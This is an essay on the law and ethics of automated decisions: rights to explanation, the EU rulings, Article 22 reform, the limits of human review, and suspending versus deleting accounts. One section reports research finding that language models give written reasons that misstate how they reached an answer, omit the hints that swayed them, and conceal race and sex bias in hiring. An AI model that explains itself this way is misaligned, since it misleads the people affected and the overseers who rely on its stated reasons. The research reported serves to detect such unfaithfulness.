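1. Some institutions have great power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.
2. These institutions are fair and legitimate only if people can help shape the rules, plan their lives around them, and challenge mistakes. Vredenburgh calls these abilities informed self-advocacy.
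3. People cannot do these things without explanations of the rules.
4. Institutions can provide such explanations at a tolerable cost.
5. So people have a right to them.

To support the third premise, Vredenburgh describes Kyle Behm, an American who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none, though he was qualified for them. All the employers used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people with the same evidence would not have known what to do with it, because nobody had told them why the test was supposed to matter.

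The fourth premise faces a dilemma, because a simple explanation may be too vague to use, while a detailed one may be too expensive to produce and too hard to understand. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions give a high-level description of their rules and provide free experts to help people apply it. Caseworkers used to do this in Indiana. After the state automated its welfare system, it sent claimants notices for "failure to cooperate", and they had nobody to call to find out which signature was missing. Vredenburgh would forbid a procedure if an important harm or entitlement is at stake and nobody can explain the procedure well enough for people to follow it.

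She thinks people rarely need the reasons for the decision in their own case, and she uses Robodebt as an example. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, recipients could see why their debts were wrong. But Hanson already knew that Meta prohibits fraud. To defend herself, she needed to know which post Meta considered fraudulent. A general description of the rules is therefore enough when the rule is at fault, but someone falsely accused also needs to know what she is supposed to have done. Platforms can object that details help real fraudsters avoid detection, though naming a post reveals much less than listing the signals that led the software to flag it.

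Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Their scepticism is most plausible when another remedy works better. A claimant whose agency promptly rechecks her case and restores her payments may not care how the software works. But if the agency refuses, she can't argue with it effectively until she knows its reasons.

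### What the law requires companies to disclose

An Austrian woman, identified in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract that cost €10 a month. The phone company refused because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment. When she asked for an explanation, the firm gave her information that made her credit look very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received a proper explanation, but the authority in Vienna responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to do so.

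In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data when a decision rests solely on automated processing and significantly affects them. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and it must let the person understand which of their data the system used and how. A complex formula does not satisfy this duty, nor does a description of every step of the calculation. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The claimant, CK, might learn, for example, that she would have passed the credit check if she had lived at her address for two more years.

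Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets limited what it had to reveal, and Austrian law generally gave them priority. The Court rejected any blanket exception for trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

The ruling greatly helps people who want to contest a decision, because it requires disclosing the actual basis of the result, not just a plausible story. But it came more than five years after CK had won in Austria, a very long time to wait for an explanation of a refused phone contract, and it gave her no right to the contract.

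### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A language model can explain any decision in fluent prose, but the explanation may not meet the duty to give reasons, because it may not describe what produced the decision. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which is correct arithmetic but not the method it had used.

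In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without hints about the answer, then looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

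Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found the same problem in a setting closer to binding decisions. They asked models to screen job applicants in realistic conditions and varied the names to suggest different races and sexes. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female applicants, but the models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias. A rejected applicant who asked for reasons would have been told about his skills and experience, not about the effect of his race or sex. The written reasoning of newer models may reveal more or less of such bias, so an institution would need to repeat the tests on the model it uses.

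Human officials are not clearly better at explaining their decisions. In the war-crimes experiment that Posner and Saran later repeated with GPT-4o, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn (2016) also read the judges' written reasons. The judges discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's personal characteristics, which had shifted the rate of upheld convictions by 45 percentage points. The judges may have hidden their real reasons or not known them.

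A false reason can still be useful. If an agency says that it stopped a woman's benefits because she missed an appointment on 3 May, she can show that she attended, even if something else led to the decision. But a false reason can also hide discrimination, since an official or a model can give a respectable ground for rejecting almost anyone. The best way to detect this in a machine is to change one fact and run the case again, as Bone and colleagues did with hiring models. Investigators can't do this with an official, but they can question her under oath and read her emails, which is how Australians learned about the warnings over Robodebt.

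### The non-delegable core

Engin and colleagues argue that governments should never delegate certain decisions to machines, however good the machines become. These decisions involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgements that nobody can fully specify in advance. They call this class the non-delegable core, and their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Governing power is legitimate only if someone answers for its use, and that someone must be open to punishment, removal or correction.
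2. Only people can answer in this way. Engineers can inspect a machine's outputs, but the machine cannot bear responsibility for them.
3. For decisions in the core, the person who answers must take part in the act of deciding, and it is not enough for her to supervise from a distance or review the results later.
4. So a machine should not make these decisions alone.

Unlike the usual complaint that machines lack wisdom or compassion, this objection does not depend on any defect in their decisions. Engin and colleagues accept that software may be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect, but argue that this improves the decisions without changing who answers for them. They do not think a second AI system can solve the problem by reviewing the first, since that only makes the chain longer. They also reject the suggestion that people decide by writing the rules, because rules do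 not cover unforeseen cases, such as that of the claimant whose only bus never came.

The first two premises are plausible, but the third does not follow from them. Engin and colleagues themselves describe the traditional system in which a minister answers to parliament for every decision made under her authority. She takes part in almost none of them. If she can answer for the judgement of 2,000 caseworkers she has never met, she can also answer for software that she approved and can switch off. A defender of the argument might say that a caseworker was at least present in each case. That may matter for Susienka's reasons, but the minister could lose her job over bad decisions either way.

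The core is also very broad. A speed camera fine is an exercise of coercive power, but few people think an official must take part in issuing each one. Engin and colleagues leave others to work out the details in fields such as criminal justice and welfare.

They also warn that more accurate systems make the problem worse, because the pressure to delegate to them is stronger and their results are harder to second-guess. This is a serious concern, but their example, Robodebt, fits it badly. Lawyers had questioned its use of income averaging before the scheme began, and people with the power to stop it let it continue, but not because the method seemed too good to question.

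Engin and colleagues are more convincing about patterns of decisions than about single ones. Removing one post rarely needs an official's attention, but millions of removals can narrow what the public hears without anyone intending it. They therefore want an institution that continuously monitors such patterns and has the power to correct them. This fits Douek's view that regulators should examine whole systems, and it does not require a person to take part in every removal.

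Accountability for individual decisions requires a named person who has the power to change or stop the system and who will lose something if it does serious harm. Having an official sign each decision gives the claimant another named person, but an official who had no time to read the file may take the blame for a choice that other people made.

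## Human review: what the law promises and what reviewers do

Officials who sign decisions they had no time to read are often there because a rule requires a person to take part. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed such a requirement, often in ethical guidelines. It distinguishes three rights:

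1. A right to contest: software may decide, but a person must look at the case again if the decision subject objects.
2. A right to opt out: the decision subject can ask for a person to decide instead of the software.
3. A right to exclude machines: software may not make this kind of decision about anyone.

The right to contest a decision is the cheapest form of human review, because the institution pays reviewers only for the cases people dispute. It protects people against mistakes they notice and can argue about. But the decision usually stands while they wait for a review, and people who never complain gain nothing.

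Opting out of automated decisions helps people who expect software to get their case wrong, or who object to being judged by a machine even when it is right. But the institution has to keep trained staff ready even if few people ask for them, and fraudsters can choose whichever is easier to fool, the software or the staff. The right also does little good if asking for a person means waiting six months longer.

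Excluding machines protects people who would never learn that they could complain or opt out. It can also protect an interest that no individual can waive, the public's interest in having officials who can refuse an unjust order. But it denies everyone the choice of a machine, including those who would have preferred one because it makes fewer mistakes.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces the legal right to a human decision to a French law of 1978, which banned relying solely on automated profiling in certain decisions about human conduct. Its best-known descendant, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

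An institution may automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In cases of contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Lyons, Velloso and Miller note in *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) that official guidance points to an internal review by the institution but does not specify how to conduct one.

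Shany describes Article 22 of the GDPR as a right to opt out, but the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition on fully automated decisions that applies even if nobody invokes it. On the Court's reading, the article allows exceptions and gives people a right to contest some of the decisions made under them.

An institution cannot avoid the prohibition by having someone approve whatever the software produces. European regulators' guidelines from 2018 require that person to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

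The Court closed another loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only a general description, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the decisions. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it had not calculated it.

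The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumer loans. The ruling is therefore based on actual control of the outcome, which Aghion and Tirole called real authority. It does not specify how often a lender must depart from the scores to show that it is making its own decisions.

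The EU is now revising Article 22. The European Commission proposed a package of changes to digital law on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the Commission's text would turn the article's prohibition into a permission with conditions.

The member states' governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop it. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), also describes a text that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions.

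But the governments' draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (June 2026), would make the exception for contracts easier to use. One of its recitals, or explanatory passages, says that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with plenty of loan officers could then argue that automated refusals are necessary. Rejected applicants would keep the right to contest them.

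None of this is law yet, so the original Article 22 still applies in December 2026. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Parliament expects to agree its own position in February and that negotiations will begin after that.

### Platforms and the British rule

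The EU's Digital Services Act lets platforms remove posts and close accounts automatically. Users then have at least six months to complain free of charge, and all but the smallest platforms must decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

Camille Hanson lives in Portugal, so this rule should have covered her appeal to Meta. If software alone refused it, Meta broke the rule. But a platform might argue that "supervision" includes having one employee monitor software that handles 10,000 complaints a day. That reading would give users little protection, because nobody would have to look at any particular complaint.

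The United Kingdom kept the EU's rule when it left the Union, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British institutions have been allowed to make most significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about the decisions, let them respond, and provide human intervention to anyone who contests the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement".

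British law has thus largely replaced its rule against automated decisions with a right to contest them, and the Council's text would make a smaller change in the same direction for the EU. When the law lets institutions automate more initial decisions, people depend more on the reviewer.

### Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, doubts that reviewers can do what these laws expect. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly like this:

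1. The policies rely on people to notice when an algorithm is wrong or biased and to correct it.
2. Experiments show that people cannot do this reliably. They follow bad advice, and they also override good advice.
3. So the policies do not provide the protection they promise.
4. But they make flawed systems look safe enough to use, and they let vendors and agencies shift responsibility to the reviewers.
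5. So an agency should have to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public decides whether to allow it.

The fourth step matters because it implies that a weak safeguard can do harm. If a legislature would have rejected a system without human review, and the review does nothing, the requirement has left people worse off.

Human reviewers may defer to an automated system when it is wrong, and this automation bias can be very strong even among experts. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

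Training does not remove the problem. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for doctors whose advice contained no planted errors. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

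A hiring experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) is closer to the decisions that Article 22 covers. They asked 528 people online to choose which job applicants to interview. Participants with no AI advice, or with unbiased advice, chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the simulated AI's recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. A law that relied on such reviewers to prevent discrimination would have failed, but these participants weren't professional recruiters and faced no consequences for choosing badly.

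### When overrides help

Reviewers can also fail by overriding the machine too often. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations on bail. They found 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these overrides were no better than random. But the other 10% improved on the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

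Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do better than either when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Adding a reviewer to a very accurate system may therefore increase the number of mistakes.

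If reviewers can lift bans but not impose them, the only new errors they can introduce are wrongful permissions. An institution that considers wrongful refusals much worse than wrongful permissions may accept more mistakes overall in exchange for fewer wrongful refusals.

Some evidence also goes against Green's second step. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands with a total of 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This suggests that people don't automatically defer to machines, though it doesn't show that the participants followed the right advice.

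Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who answer calls about possible child abuse see a computed risk score. A technical fault had made some scores wrong, and staff were less likely to follow those scores even though nobody had told them about the fault. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, whereas participants in many experiments have little information beyond what the software uses.

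A reviewer who hears an appeal has a similar advantage, because the person affected can supply a fact that the software lacked. Green's evidence mainly concerns people who see a machine's advice before making a first decision, so it counts less against a right to contest a decision. In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube reversed about half of the removals that users appealed. Reviewers who always deferred to the software would have reversed hardly any, though the figure does not prove that the reversals were correct.

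### Review of an accurate machine

As software makes fewer mistakes, the remaining ones get harder for reviewers to find. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

If reviewers of refusals behave the same way, they will be less likely to catch each wrongful refusal as the software improves. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 refusals. If half are wrong, they miss 7% of the 5,000 mistakes, or 350. If only 1% are wrong, they miss 30% of the 100 mistakes, or 30. Far fewer mistakes go uncorrected in the second case, but each wrongly refused person is over four times as likely to have the mistake missed.

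At five minutes a file, reviewers also spend about 11 minutes for each mistake they correct in the first case and 12 hours in the second. In the second case, managers will see that reviewers agree with the software more than 99% of the time and will be tempted to cut the reviewers' hours.

### The moral crumple zone

The person left in charge of such a system can take the blame for its failures despite having limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". The operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

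One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed. The light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening and made the accident worse, and many accounts blamed them rather than the panel's designers.

The person in the crumple zone can be partly to blame, as a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her but failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded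 guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Vasquez deserved some blame, but Uber had given her the tedious job of monitoring a car that seldom required her to intervene.

Clyde (2021) makes a similar complaint in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* about content moderators, who take responsibility for decisions but have no power over the system. The software chooses which posts they see, and the company gives them a checklist to fill in. At thirty seconds a case, a moderator would sign 960 decisions in an eight-hour day. If she wrongly banned someone on that schedule, it would be easy to blame her because her name is on the file, but it would be unfair.

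### Five minutes or thirty seconds

Clyde also argues that proper review defeats the purpose of automation, because a company with enough people to review decisions carefully could have had them make the decisions in the first place. This is true when every case needs a decision, as with loan applications, but not when the task is to find rare violations. On the imaginary platform with a million accounts, reviewers would need about 83,000 hours to spend five minutes on each account. If they checked only the 5,945 accounts that software flags, they would need about 495 hours.

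Thirteen people could do that in a 40-hour week. If the company allows only thirty seconds per account, the work takes about 50 hours, which one person could almost finish in a week. This saves about 445 hours, but a reviewer can hardly open an account's recent posts in thirty seconds, let alone read a letter from its owner.

How much the saving harms users depends on how much more accurate the slower reviews are. Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the 4,995 honest users when they have five minutes per case and 20% when they have thirty seconds. The five-minute reviews then save 3,996 people from a ban, and the thirty-second reviews save 999. Each extra person saved takes about nine minutes of work, which is little time to spend to prevent someone from losing a business.

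Giving reviewers more time may not make them less likely to defer to wrong advice. Emely Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology specialists who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. Wrong advice from software led the specialists to abandon correct estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the effect more severe. However, these specialists could see all the evidence in one image. Someone who reviews a ban may have to read months of posts, and can miss evidence entirely if she is rushed.

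### The Oversight Board's account cases

In June 2026 the Oversight Board decided its first case about a permanent ban. It upheld the ban on the man who had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face, because his threats were severe. He had also ignored many warnings, and Meta had restricted his account ten times.

Human review was part of what went wrong in this case. When the journalist first complained to Meta employees she knew, the company's internal teams removed a post that insulted her but took no action against the two threats, which they identified only after a second complaint. These teams were specialists handling a case sent by colleagues, advantages that an ordinary reviewer lacks. The Board suggests that vague guidance may explain the failure, since Meta had no clear framework for deciding when a threat justifies a permanent ban.

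The more than 750 public comments mostly concerned the opposite mistake. Many people said Meta had banned them for posting material that sexually exploited children, though they had never posted anything like it. Some opened new accounts and paid for a subscription that promises round-the-clock support, but got no useful help.

The Board responded with principles for all social media companies. It wants companies to tell banned users which rule they broke, how to appeal, and whether automation or a government request played a part, and to let them see this information even after they lose the account. It also wants people to review borderline cases on appeal. It considers human review especially important for what it calls "one and done" bans, which follow a single violation, because an automated mistake there harms the user much more than a removed post or a strike.

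The principles on reporting are less demanding. The Board asks companies to publish how many accounts they close and under which rules, with figures by region and language. It doesn't ask how many appeals succeed or how often reviewers overrule the software, so a company could follow these principles without revealing whether its appeals process works.

The decision bound Meta only on the ban. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, though it expects to make some in later account cases. It still cannot take account cases directly from users, so Hanson could not have brought hers. Meta chose the case the Board decided.

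The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes a second case, which the Board announced on 2 December. The Instagram account had a racial slur in its name and showed leaders of Romania's fascist movement in its profile picture. It had posted nothing else. Two users reported the account, a human reviewer found a violation, and Meta closed it. The owner did not appeal, and Meta itself again referred the case to the Board.

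People reviewed the evidence before both bans, so neither case directly tests many commenters' complaint that software had banned them and then refused their appeals. The second case may still produce useful recommendations on reasons and penalties.

### Which cases should people review?

An institution that cannot carefully review every case has to choose which ones its staff will see. The table compares four designs on the imaginary platform, assuming that each review takes five minutes and that reviewers recognise 80% of the honest users they see. It leaves out any fraudsters that reviewers release by mistake.

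| Design | Accounts reviewed | Hours | Honest users cleared | Honest users still banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged accounts | 5,945 | 495 | 3,996 | 999 |
| The 2,000 least certain flags, of which 1,900 are honest | 2,000 | 167 | 1,520 | 3,475 |
| A random sample of flags | 400 | 33 | 269 | 4,726 |
| On request, if 44% of honest users and 20% of fraudsters appeal | 2,388 | 199 | 1,758 | 3,237 |

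Reviewing every flag clears the most people, and the platform can do it before any ban takes effect. This is the right design here because 84% of the flags are wrong and a ban can destroy someone's income. If a system's refusals were almost always right, reviewers would spend nearly all their time confirming them.

Reviewing uncertain cases is a good use of staff time if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, but on this platform it isn't good enough. After reviewers check the 2,000 least certain flags, 78% of the remaining 3,945 are against honest users. The Board's call to prioritise borderline cases has the same weakness, because cases the software gets wrong with high confidence never reach a reviewer. A platform can reduce this danger by sending every "one and done" ban to a reviewer, however confident the software is.

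Reviewing a random sample helps few people directly, but it measures how well the system performs. If reviewers had enough time to judge correctly, checking 400 flags would show the platform that 84% of its bans were of honest users, to within about four percentage points. Managers could then suspend the system. The same method can't detect wrongful permissions when violations are so rare. The software misses only 50 fraudsters among 994,055 unflagged accounts, so a sample of 400 would almost certainly contain none.

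Review on request lets people supply facts that the software lacks, but only if they know how to ask. The 44% in the table comes from a survey by Sarah Myers West, which Lyons and colleagues summarise. Of 519 social media users, 230 had appealed against a moderation decision, and many of them had trouble doing so. Some platforms had no appeals process, and others gave no instructions. The true share could be much lower, since users appealed against fewer than 3% of YouTube's removals in 2020, although people have more reason to complain about losing an account than losing a video.

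These designs work better together. A platform could review every flag that would lead to an immediate permanent ban, let users contest lesser penalties, and check a random sample of everything else. It could also choose reviewers by their results, since Angelova and colleagues found that a minority of judges overrode the algorithm well.

Reviewers may also do better if they form their own view before seeing the AI's recommendation. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own answer first. In an experiment with 199 participants, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing an explanation did. However, participants liked them less, and managers under time pressure may dislike them even more.

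An institution can test any review design by planting cases with known answers among the real ones, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests. For bans, these should include honest accounts made to look as if the software had flagged them. Green's proposal would require a public agency to present evidence of this kind before it starts using a system, and a regulator could ask the same of a company. If reviewers clear hardly any of the planted honest accounts, their approval should not count as meaningful human involvement under Article 22 or the British Act.

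## Whether the decision, its effects and the delegation can be undone

A reviewer who clears an honest user may do so too late to help her. Her customers may have left by then, or the company may have erased her photographs. People who call a decision reversible can mean any of three things:

1. Someone can cancel the decision.
2. Someone can repair the harm it has done.
3. The institution can take back the power it gave to the machine.

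### Jasmine Ault's accounts

On 24 September 2026, without warning, Meta shut down the 20-year-old Facebook account and two Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a marketing worker in Toronto. The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won’t let her talk to a human* (2026) reports that she could reach only chatbots, which did not solve the problem. Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that it had closed the case and that she could not appeal again, according to SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), a blog post relaying CBC News reporting. She then paid US$14.99 for a subscription that she thought included human support, but it connected her to another chatbot.

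Meta has not said publicly which rule Ault broke. Her own guess is that a hacker had tried to get in, since the account's history showed logins that looked suspicious, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban was a mistake.

If it was, Meta could probably have cancelled it easily, as it did with Camille Hanson's ban after a newspaper asked. Meta also refused an appeal from Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, but restored her business account in 2025 after ABC News contacted the company. But Ault could not reach anyone with the power to do the same for her.

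Cancelling the ban would not repair all the harm. Ault used her accounts to attract consulting clients, who can no longer see her work, and she worries that friends think she has blocked them. A client who hired somebody else in October may never come back. Meta could repair some of the harm without cancelling the ban by sending Ault a copy of her photographs, but she would still be without her contacts.

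Neither remedy would stop Meta from using software to make the next decision. Meta could restore Ault's accounts and still use the software to decide about everyone else's, and withdrawing the software would not by itself lift her ban.

American courts offer little help to people in her position. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* reports that a federal appeals court rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta broke their agreement by cancelling the site's Facebook account. The court held that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protected Meta because it was acting as a publisher.

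Canada's privacy commissioner has made more progress. He opened an investigation in April 2026 because complaints about lost accounts kept increasing. On 3 December the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published a letter in which Meta promises to make appeals easier to find within six months. The Canadian Press' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports that 60 people had complained of being locked out. The commissioner has paused the investigation and can resume it if Meta breaks its promises.

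Meta admitted no wrongdoing. It told the commissioner that when it disables a Canadian's account, it names the specific rule and explains how it made the decision. But Meta reportedly told Ault only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules".

### Option value

Economists have a general argument for caution about irreversible choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974) applied it to the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose a landowner can either preserve a forest or permanently clear it. If she preserves it this year, she can still choose either option next year, when she will know more about what the forest is worth. Keeping that choice open is an extra benefit of preserving the forest now, and economists call it option value or quasi-option value.

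OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives an example in which a forest's owner waits a year and then either preserves or clears it. Preserving it is worth 320 if the forest turns out to be valuable and 60 if it does not, while clearing it is worth 140 either way. If the two outcomes are equally likely, an owner who has to fix next year's plan today should choose preservation, which is worth 190 on average. An owner who can wait to learn the forest's value before deciding will preserve a valuable forest and clear a poor one, which is worth 230 on average. The option value is the difference between the two averages, 40.

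Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. In simpler notation, if P and C are next year's values of preserving and clearing, and E is the average over everything that might happen, then:

option value = E[max(P, C)] − max(E[P], E[C])

The owner learns before she chooses in the first term, and after she chooses in the second. The difference can't be negative, because she can always ignore new information. It doesn't depend on her disliking risk. It is zero if no information will arrive, or if nothing she could learn would change her choice.

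Suspending an account, unlike permanently deleting it, leaves the final decision open. A suspension has option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with more information, only if someone uses the time to gather that information. If the same software processes the same data a week later, the user has lost a week of access and the decision is no better informed.

### Deleting now or suspending first

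On the imaginary platform with a million accounts, only 16% of fraud flags are right, because fraud is rare. Suppose deleting an honest user's account does 1,000 units of harm, each day of wrongful suspension does 5, and each review counts as another 20. The table shows the average total per flag if the platform deletes flagged accounts at once or suspends them for seven days while someone reviews them.

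| Response | Review | Wrongful suspension | Wrongful deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 0 | 0 | 840 | 840 |
| Suspend, and reviewers make no mistakes | 20 | 29 | 0 | 49 |
| Suspend, and reviewers confirm a tenth of wrongful bans | 20 | 29 | 84 | 133 |
| Suspend, and reviewers confirm every ban | 20 | 29 | 840 | 889 |

Suspending accounts pending review costs far less than deleting them immediately, unless the reviewers save almost none of the honest users. The break-even point is about 6%. If the reviewers approve every deletion, suspension is worse, because the platform pays for the review and honest users still lose their accounts a week later.

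More accurate software weakens the case for suspension. If a share *w* of flags is wrong, the average loss per flag is 1,000*w* with immediate deletion and 20 + 35*w* with suspension and perfect review. The two are equal when *w* is about 2%, so deletion leads to a smaller loss only if more than about 98% of flags are right. That threshold falls if wrongly deleted users lose less. If they had barely started using their accounts and lost only 100 each, it would be about 69%.

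The model leaves out the fraudsters whom reviewers release by mistake. It also assumes that every day of suspension is equally harmful, although a business may survive a week without its account and fail after a month, and a few hours mattered greatly to No Kings. Finally, it assumes the same loss for every honest user, although some have backed up their photographs and others earn their living through their accounts.

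It also adds up losses that fall on different people. The platform pays 20 for each review, while honest users bear nearly all the harm of a wrongful deletion. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore delete every flagged account at once. A company has a reason to suspend first only if it cares about its users, fears losing them, or must answer to a court or regulator for the harm.

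### When waiting does the damage

Waiting can do irreparable harm too. The OECD points out that a government that waits for better climate science avoids spending money it can't recover, but the planet may warm irreversibly in the meantime.

The Oversight Board found that Meta exposed a journalist, pictured with a bullseye over her face, to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period" by failing to review two threats promptly. The Board cites a survey of women journalists in which more than 40% had suffered offline harm linked to attacks that began online. It thinks the delay was also unfair to the man who made the threats, because earlier penalties might have given him more chances to change his behaviour.

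This is an objection to leaving an account active during a review, not to suspending it. On the imaginary platform, a week's suspension does honest users an average of 29 units of harm per flag. Leaving flagged accounts active for that week would let fraudsters carry on, but they hold only 16% of those accounts. It would therefore do more harm than suspending everyone only if each fraudster did more than about 26 units of harm a day. A fraudster who empties pensioners' bank accounts does much more than that, but one who exaggerates the benefits of a vitamin pill may not.

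### Acting first and reviewing soon

Fast action followed by a proper review can meet both concerns if the temporary measure stops the danger and does little lasting harm. A platform can hide a threatening post within seconds and have a person look at it the same day. If it suspects fraud, it can freeze payments and leave the user's messages alone. The Oversight Board, which wants more penalties short of a permanent ban, suggests a read-only mode in which users keep their accounts but can't post. If read-only mode did 1 unit of harm a day instead of 5, then with a week in this mode and accurate review, the harm per flag would be about 26 units instead of 49.

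Temporary measures work badly when a few days matter. A claimant with no savings may miss her rent if an agency stops her benefits for a week. Unless there is strong evidence of fraud, the agency should keep paying her while someone reviews the case. It may later have to recover money from people who can hardly afford to repay it, but that is usually better than leaving honest claimants without food.

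A temporary measure also needs safeguards to keep it temporary. The first is to notify the user of what she allegedly did, through a channel other than the account she can no longer open.

The institution must also keep her data until the case is over. A company that erases an account destroys the evidence for the appeal along with everything the user wants back. Keeping the data reduces privacy, and some people who lose an account would rather have their data deleted. The company can lessen this problem by letting users download their data and choose earlier deletion.

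If nobody has confirmed a suspension within seven days, the account should be restored automatically. Otherwise a backlog can turn the suspension into a permanent ban that nobody decided to impose. The US Supreme Court set a similar rule for film censors, requiring them to license a film or go to court within a fixed period. When a suspension involves a credible threat to someone's life, a named person could extend it and record why.

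Finally, the institution has to restore what it took. A platform has to return the user's followers and search ranking as well as the login, and remove the strike so that it does not count towards another ban. It could also tell the user's contacts that the suspension was a mistake, which would help someone like Ault, whose friends may think she has blocked them. Compensation can make up for some of the remaining harm, but Robodebt's victims waited years for theirs.

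### Taking the power back

An institution can usually switch off an AI system in a day, but going back to making the decisions itself is harder if the people who used to make them have left. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing an AI voice system for customer calls. The union objected that calls were increasing, and in August the bank apologised and let the staff keep their jobs. Reversing the cuts was easy because only a few weeks had passed and 45 jobs were involved. It would be much harder at Meta, where employees say some moderation teams have shrunk by up to half.

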